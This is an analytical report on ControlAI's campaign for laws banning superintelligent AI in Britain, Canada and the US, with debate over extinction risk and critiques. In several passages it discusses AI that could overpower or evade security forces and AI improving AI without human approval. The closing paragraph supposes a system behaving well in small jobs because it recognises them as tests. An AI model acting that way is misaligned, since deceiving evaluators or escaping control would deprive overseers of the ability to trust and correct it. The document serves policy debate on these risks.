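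The government rejected the call for a "kill switch" in September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reported the Cabinet Office's view that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere. This objection is good where the model runs on foreign servers, but weaker where an attack comes from a British data centre, the case Sobel's amendment was written for.

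On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. *A Narrow Path* also called for outside inspection, but this similarity is not evidence that ControlAI influenced the amendment.

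### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. ControlAI drafted it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the day before. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

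The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* restores the prohibition that the campaign statement leaves out. It counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with a further daily fine if it carried on. A company with a turnover of £3.65 billion could therefore pay up to £365 million, plus £500,000 a day. Courts would also order the models, code and equipment involved to be destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence.

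The draft also restricts steps towards superintelligence. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one uses and, where known, what for. Developers would have to filter training data and take other precautions to avoid making their models materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons.

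AI research carried out by AI would be a crime if a system shaped the goals or methods without a person approving each main stage in advance. The maximum penalties would be the same as for developing superintelligence. This rule is softer than the plan's ban on AIs improving AIs, because a lab could still use AI to help build its next model if a person approved each stage.

The bill omits the 20-year term in *A Narrow Path*, leaving the ban with no end date. It also omits the plan's fixed compute thresholds and licences. The Home Secretary would set many of the detailed rules and could hand enforcement to a public authority, whereas the plan calls for a regulator independent of politics.

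Limiting abilities instead of the size of training runs partly answers the objection that better algorithms would make a compute threshold ineffective, because a small model that became much better at hacking would still be restricted. But programming and hacking draw on many of the same skills, so a developer could break the rules by making an ordinary improvement to a general model. The draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever a model gets materially better at one of the listed abilities. A court would then have to decide whether the developer had properly considered that risk.

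The bill also contains a drafting mistake, as the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection and so applies to no offence. Parliament could easily correct this. A bigger gap is that the bill does not cover work done wholly outside the UK. ControlAI proposes to address this by obliging the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year.

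On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Some signatories, including John McDonnell, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, are also on ControlAI's list of supporters. The letter is a better guide to support for a ban than the campaign statement, which had 93 signatories at Westminster in May.

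The government had already declined to back a ban on superintelligent AI. It did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

Part of the difficulty is that ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, while ministers decide which bills the government supports. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. As the researchers point out, ControlAI was not focusing on ministers, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

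### Where government policy stands

In July 2026 the government was still presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. In the Lords it pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

On 30 November, Burnham set out a different priority in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *Business Quarter* reported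 in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

Burnham now shares ControlAI's concern about self-improving AI and intends to raise AI control at the G20, as the letter's signatories had asked. That doesn't show that they persuaded him. His proposed compact does not include a ban on superintelligence, and the government has not yet introduced the binding regulation that the campaign statement calls for.

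### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across its four countries by March 2026 and more than 400 by August. Its Canadian campaign has made the most progress of those outside Britain. Ishual, a former AI safety researcher from Yoshua Bengio's group, runs that campaign and reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) that he briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers between July 2025 and November 2026, nearly a third of the federal parliament. The work also led to parliamentary hearings, at which Miotti testified.

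Canadian supporters endorse much more than British ones. They call on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. By late November, more than 40 parliamentarians had publicly supported this, a little under a third of the number briefed, compared with about half in Britain. The stronger wording may have deterred some parliamentarians. But the two rates are hard to compare, because ControlAI published the Canadian statement only in June and one MP signed on behalf of the whole Bloc Québécois group.

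The campaign is far behind in Germany, where ControlAI listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, in April 2026. His name appeared under a statement about protecting Germans that still called on Canada to negotiate the agreement.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months, by lgonza and the co-author's count. After these briefings, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Axios calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

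Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. There is no public evidence that it helped write this bill, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, does not mention the group. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

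## What the authors say about extinction risk, and who disputes it

Legislators who back a ban on superintelligence are largely accepting an argument that Miotti has made in public since 2023. In short form it runs:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed within a few years.
2. Nobody knows how to control AI that is far more capable than people.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls could kill everyone, whichever country built it.
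4. States should therefore prohibit its development, at home and by international agreement.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is fairly uncontroversial as a description of today, but the conclusion also needs it to stay true until superintelligence arrives. Miotti expects it to, partly because experts don't agree on a solution. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a fundraising proposal from April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that experts agree on no particular way to build superintelligence safely, and that the only thing most of them can agree on is that it won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. This consensus is thin, because the same is true of every dangerous technology, and a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could accept it and still oppose a ban.

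Miotti rarely puts a number on the risk of extinction. When a LessWrong reader asked what ControlAI would do if it won, he replied that the team would get a long holiday, having averted "the most likely cause of death of the authors". The remark was half a joke, but taken literally it implies a risk of at least one in five, since cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Britain.

### From coordination to prohibition

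In a 2023 op-ed in *TIME*, Miotti argued that preventing extinction from AI required strong international coordination. His proposals from that period allowed frontier research to continue inside one secure international facility, which would keep the risk of extinction below an acceptable level. This approach assumes that someone can measure the risk. A year later, *A Narrow Path* proposed starting with a 20-year prohibition and leaving joint research to a later phase.

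*The Compendium*, from the same month, makes the case for the danger at much greater length. Miotti, Leahy, Alfour and their two co-authors stress, as the plan does, that nobody designs or fully understands modern AI systems. They add that aligning a superintelligence with human interests would take a vast research effort, and that nobody has seriously begun it.

By October 2025 Miotti was calling in *TIME* for a global movement to prohibit superintelligence. In what appears to be the print version, *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) wrote that many experts expected superintelligence within five years. A year earlier he had guessed three to fifteen years. The magazine illustrated the piece with satellite images of the ozone hole, which stopped growing after countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it. The comparison gives reason for optimism about treaties, but it makes a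 treaty against superintelligence look more likely to succeed than it is. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas a company or government that wants the power of superintelligence has no substitute for it.

Miotti testified about extinction to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons in March 2026, three months after Leahy and Alfour did. In May he published an op-ed in *The Spectator* headlined "We are closer to AI extinction than we think".

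Miotti's case in 2026 also relied more on the interests of states. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. In 2025 he had defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. By June 2026 he had added that it could subvert the security forces of major countries, which is close to the definition in ControlAI's British bill. Browne, who also appeals to states' interests, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have a strong interest in building one first, so this version of the argument works only on governments that already accept the second premise.

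Miotti leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. He told LessWrong readers that it was unclear whether work after a ban would eventually include developing it safely under adequate institutions. He said any such attempt would need an enforced ban first.

### Bilge, Kasten and Newport

Bilge's public work is more about binding commitments than about how AI might kill people. The 2023 treaty letter at aitreaty.org, published a year before *A Narrow Path*, calls for international compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, and a compliance body like the IAEA. The falling thresholds were an early answer to the strongest technical objection that readers later made to the plan.

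The series "Artificial Guarantees" documents promises that AI companies have broken or quietly weakened. In a well-known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. Broken promises like this are useful evidence for binding law because they suggest that voluntary commitments might not contain the danger, if it is real. They don't prove that superintelligence would be lethal.

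Kasten co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which starts from the possibility of extinction, and he now represents Palisade in Washington. Neither fact shows that he shares Miotti's timelines or ControlAI's later view that only a ban would be enough. *A Narrow Path* is the only reliable evidence of Newport's views on extinction.

Early in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and news outlets reported this as a call for a pause. Miotti pointed out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026) that having an option is different from using it, and that the company was still openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AIs without human involvement. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of promising safety to one audience and speed to another, and compared this to the past conduct of tobacco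 companies.

Miotti was right about the pause. But his quotations from a television interview were selective, as a reader found by comparing them with the full interview. Miotti wrote that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had sidestepped a question about losing control, but Clark ended his answer by asking how to keep control of huge numbers of fast AI scientists. Miotti also quoted Clark saying that Anthropic would keep building, and left out the next part, in which Clark complained of having a gas pedal and no brake. Another reader thought an option to pause was a reasonable goal in itself for someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions.

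### Fifty million dollars for a ban

Miotti wrote the April 2026 proposal with Alex Amadori and Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture. They estimated that a yearly budget of about $50 million would give ControlAI roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30%.

They argue that ministries and security agencies negotiate treaties but seldom take bold positions on their own. These bodies respond to legislators, the news, polls and the people around them, so a ban becomes a priority only when pressure comes from many sides at once. The authors also think the pressure must be about extinction specifically. A government that merely dislikes AI would settle for half-measures, because a real ban means giving up economic and military advantages.

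Miotti and colleagues see ignorance as the main obstacle. They say no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of the lawmakers they met, and they blame experts who worry in private but soften their language in public. They also think the politics favour them, because "approximately no one wants to die" from superintelligence. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other, but Miotti and colleagues expect much weaker organised opposition to preventing extinction.

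The money would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within six months, and for efforts the size of the British one in the other G7 countries and the EU. About $16 million would go on advertising. YouTube advertisers pay roughly $9 per thousand views, with a range of $3 to $23, so that sum would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. The authors settle on an estimate of around 2 billion views in the United States, or seven or eight per adult. They cite a marketing rule that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so spreading the views evenly would barely be enough. They suggest concentrating on a tenth of adults, which would work better.

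Paid videos have brought ControlAI far more views than its own YouTube channel. The channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Miotti told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". The view counts show that people came across the message, but not whether it influenced them.

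The weakest part is the arithmetic behind the 10%. In a footnote the authors say that the probabilities come "mostly" from "gut feeling", and list six barriers that they had in mind:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its lower estimates, such as advertising views per dollar, hold up.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
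- Superintelligence becomes a top-ten political issue in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that champion a ban stay focused on extinction.
- The major powers, including China, join, or the coalition is strong enough to deter those that stay out.

For all six to have a 10% chance of succeeding, each would need about a 68% chance once the earlier ones had been met. If each had an even chance, the probability of all six succeeding would be 1.6%. An average of 68% looks generous for a list that includes making superintelligence a leading issue in several countries and then getting the major powers to agree.

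The LessWrong post originally had the 10% in its title, and one reader downvoted it as clickbait because nothing in the text explained why the higher figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. The reader also asked for any record of accurate forecasts by ControlAI, even of its own costs and results. A co-author explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. This co-author had started by giving each barrier a probability, but stopped because adding more barriers can lower such an estimate without limit. Long chains of conditions do have that problem, but the two guesses were hardly independent, since the colleagues who made them share a strategy and an employer. The authors changed the title, and the reader withdrew the downvote.

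Another reader asked whether the estimate allowed for AI companies fighting back. Miotti said it did, and that he expected the companies to spend heavily however much money ControlAI had. He noted that Washington lobbyists had received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that one industry-backed political fund had raised over $125 million. Each sum is more than double the budget he was asking for. His answer addresses whether ControlAI's growth would provoke the industry, but it doesn't defend the claim about easy politics, because companies only have to persuade people that extinction is unlikely, not that it is acceptable.

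The reader's deeper objection was that leaders' interests conflict with everyone else's, so informing them could make things worse. The reader argued that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all heard early that AI might be dangerous and went on to found companies that build it, and that politicians who learn AI could be a superweapon may want one. The reader wanted a mass movement able to overrule leaders. Miotti agreed that a strong public movement was essential and said the plan was to inform the public as well as lawmakers. A co-author added that entrepreneurs and researchers had carried on doing their jobs, while democracies spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Governments that understood the danger of nuclear weapons built them first and agreed limits on them later, which supports both sides.

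### The dispute over candour

ControlAI asks others to be frank about extinction, so its critics have scrutinized its own record. The LessWrong commenter who accused its leaders of strategic conflation over existential risk also called them "quite consistently deceptive". Miotti asked for sources and complained that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had been making vague accusations for years.

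In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) claimed that experts had told ControlAI to talk about current issues instead of extinction, and that its success with British lawmakers proved them wrong. Habryka replied in February 2026 that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes had been misleading. He thought it exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour answered that the campaign page named concrete harms, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, and that a longer report backed them up. He invited Habryka to argue that regulating deepfakes would do more harm than good.

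Miotti's list of public statements shows that ControlAI's leaders did not hide their views on extinction. It includes Leahy's address in the House of Lords in September 2023 and a Cambridge debate the following month. The next entry is from October 2024. Miotti offered the list only as a few examples, but the gap covers the whole deepfakes campaign, the period in dispute. Leahy's January 2024 remark to *TIME* about deepfake rules as a first step partly fills the gap and supports Habryka's guess about motive.

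Alfour has said that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects "to get things going funding-wise". Miotti and colleagues call the deepfakes campaign sincere, and say the group has worked only on extinction since the end of 2024. Both accounts can be true, because people can honestly object to deepfakes and also see a campaign against them as a way to raise money and restrain AI. The evidence does not show consistent deception, but a supporter who read only the deepfakes statement would not have learned of the organisers' other aims.

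An older complaint, that ControlAI misrepresented Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is harder to answer. During the 2023 campaign against scaling policies, ControlAI wrote in its banner on X that Amodei put the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in four. He had given a range of 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". ControlAI used only the top of the range and replaced civilisational catastrophe with extinction. The commenter who pointed this out thought the group had good intentions and allowed that uncertainty is difficult to convey in a campaign. However, ControlAI now says that everything depends on the distinction between catastrophe and extinction.

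### The case against the risk itself

Nearly everyone in those arguments thinks AI might kill everybody. Many forecasters and researchers outside them consider it very unlikely.

The best-known forecasts of extinction risk from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts made predictions, exchanged arguments for months and could revise their answers. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Bilge, who describes himself as a superforecaster, is campaigning about a danger that the median superforecaster in the tournament thought remote.

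Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated the progress that followed. In a 2025 review, the institute found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. However, the review found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about extinction. The underestimates are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' implied timelines, but they are weaker evidence about the second premise, because AI can advance faster than expected and still be controllable.

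Some critics think events have already refuted the warnings. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that three years after an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, AI is far more capable and widespread and humans are still here. It adds that most "doomers" have retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while the American unemployment rate is 4.3%. Miotti still warns of extinction, but from a kind of system that nobody has yet built, so surviving weaker ones is only modest evidence against his view.

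In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They find no single text or standard argument that unites the AI safety community, and they want empirical evidence for the danger. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. One forum reader objected that insisting on a single kind of evidence is a way of avoiding an argument. But the demand for evidence has some force against Miotti, who asks governments to accept large and certain losses. He would be more persuasive if he said which results, in tests of increasingly capable systems, would lower his estimate of the risk.

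The fullest alternative is "AI as Normal Technology", published in 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and are slow to trust it with anything important. They distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and that people can restrict this access with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They also argue that a system that followed its instructions in an absurd and destructive way would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one. They favour making society resilient, and oppose bans on the spread of AI partly because bans concentrate it in a few hands.

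If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can control an AI system without understanding everything inside it, Miotti's second premise is too pessimistic. Their argument is strongest for AI that businesses and public services adopt one task at a time. It is weaker for AI that improves AI, since a laboratory can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to trust it. Gradual trust would also fail as a safeguard against a system that behaved well in minor jobs because it recognised them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, but Miotti doubts that developers could do so reliably in a system more capable than themselves.
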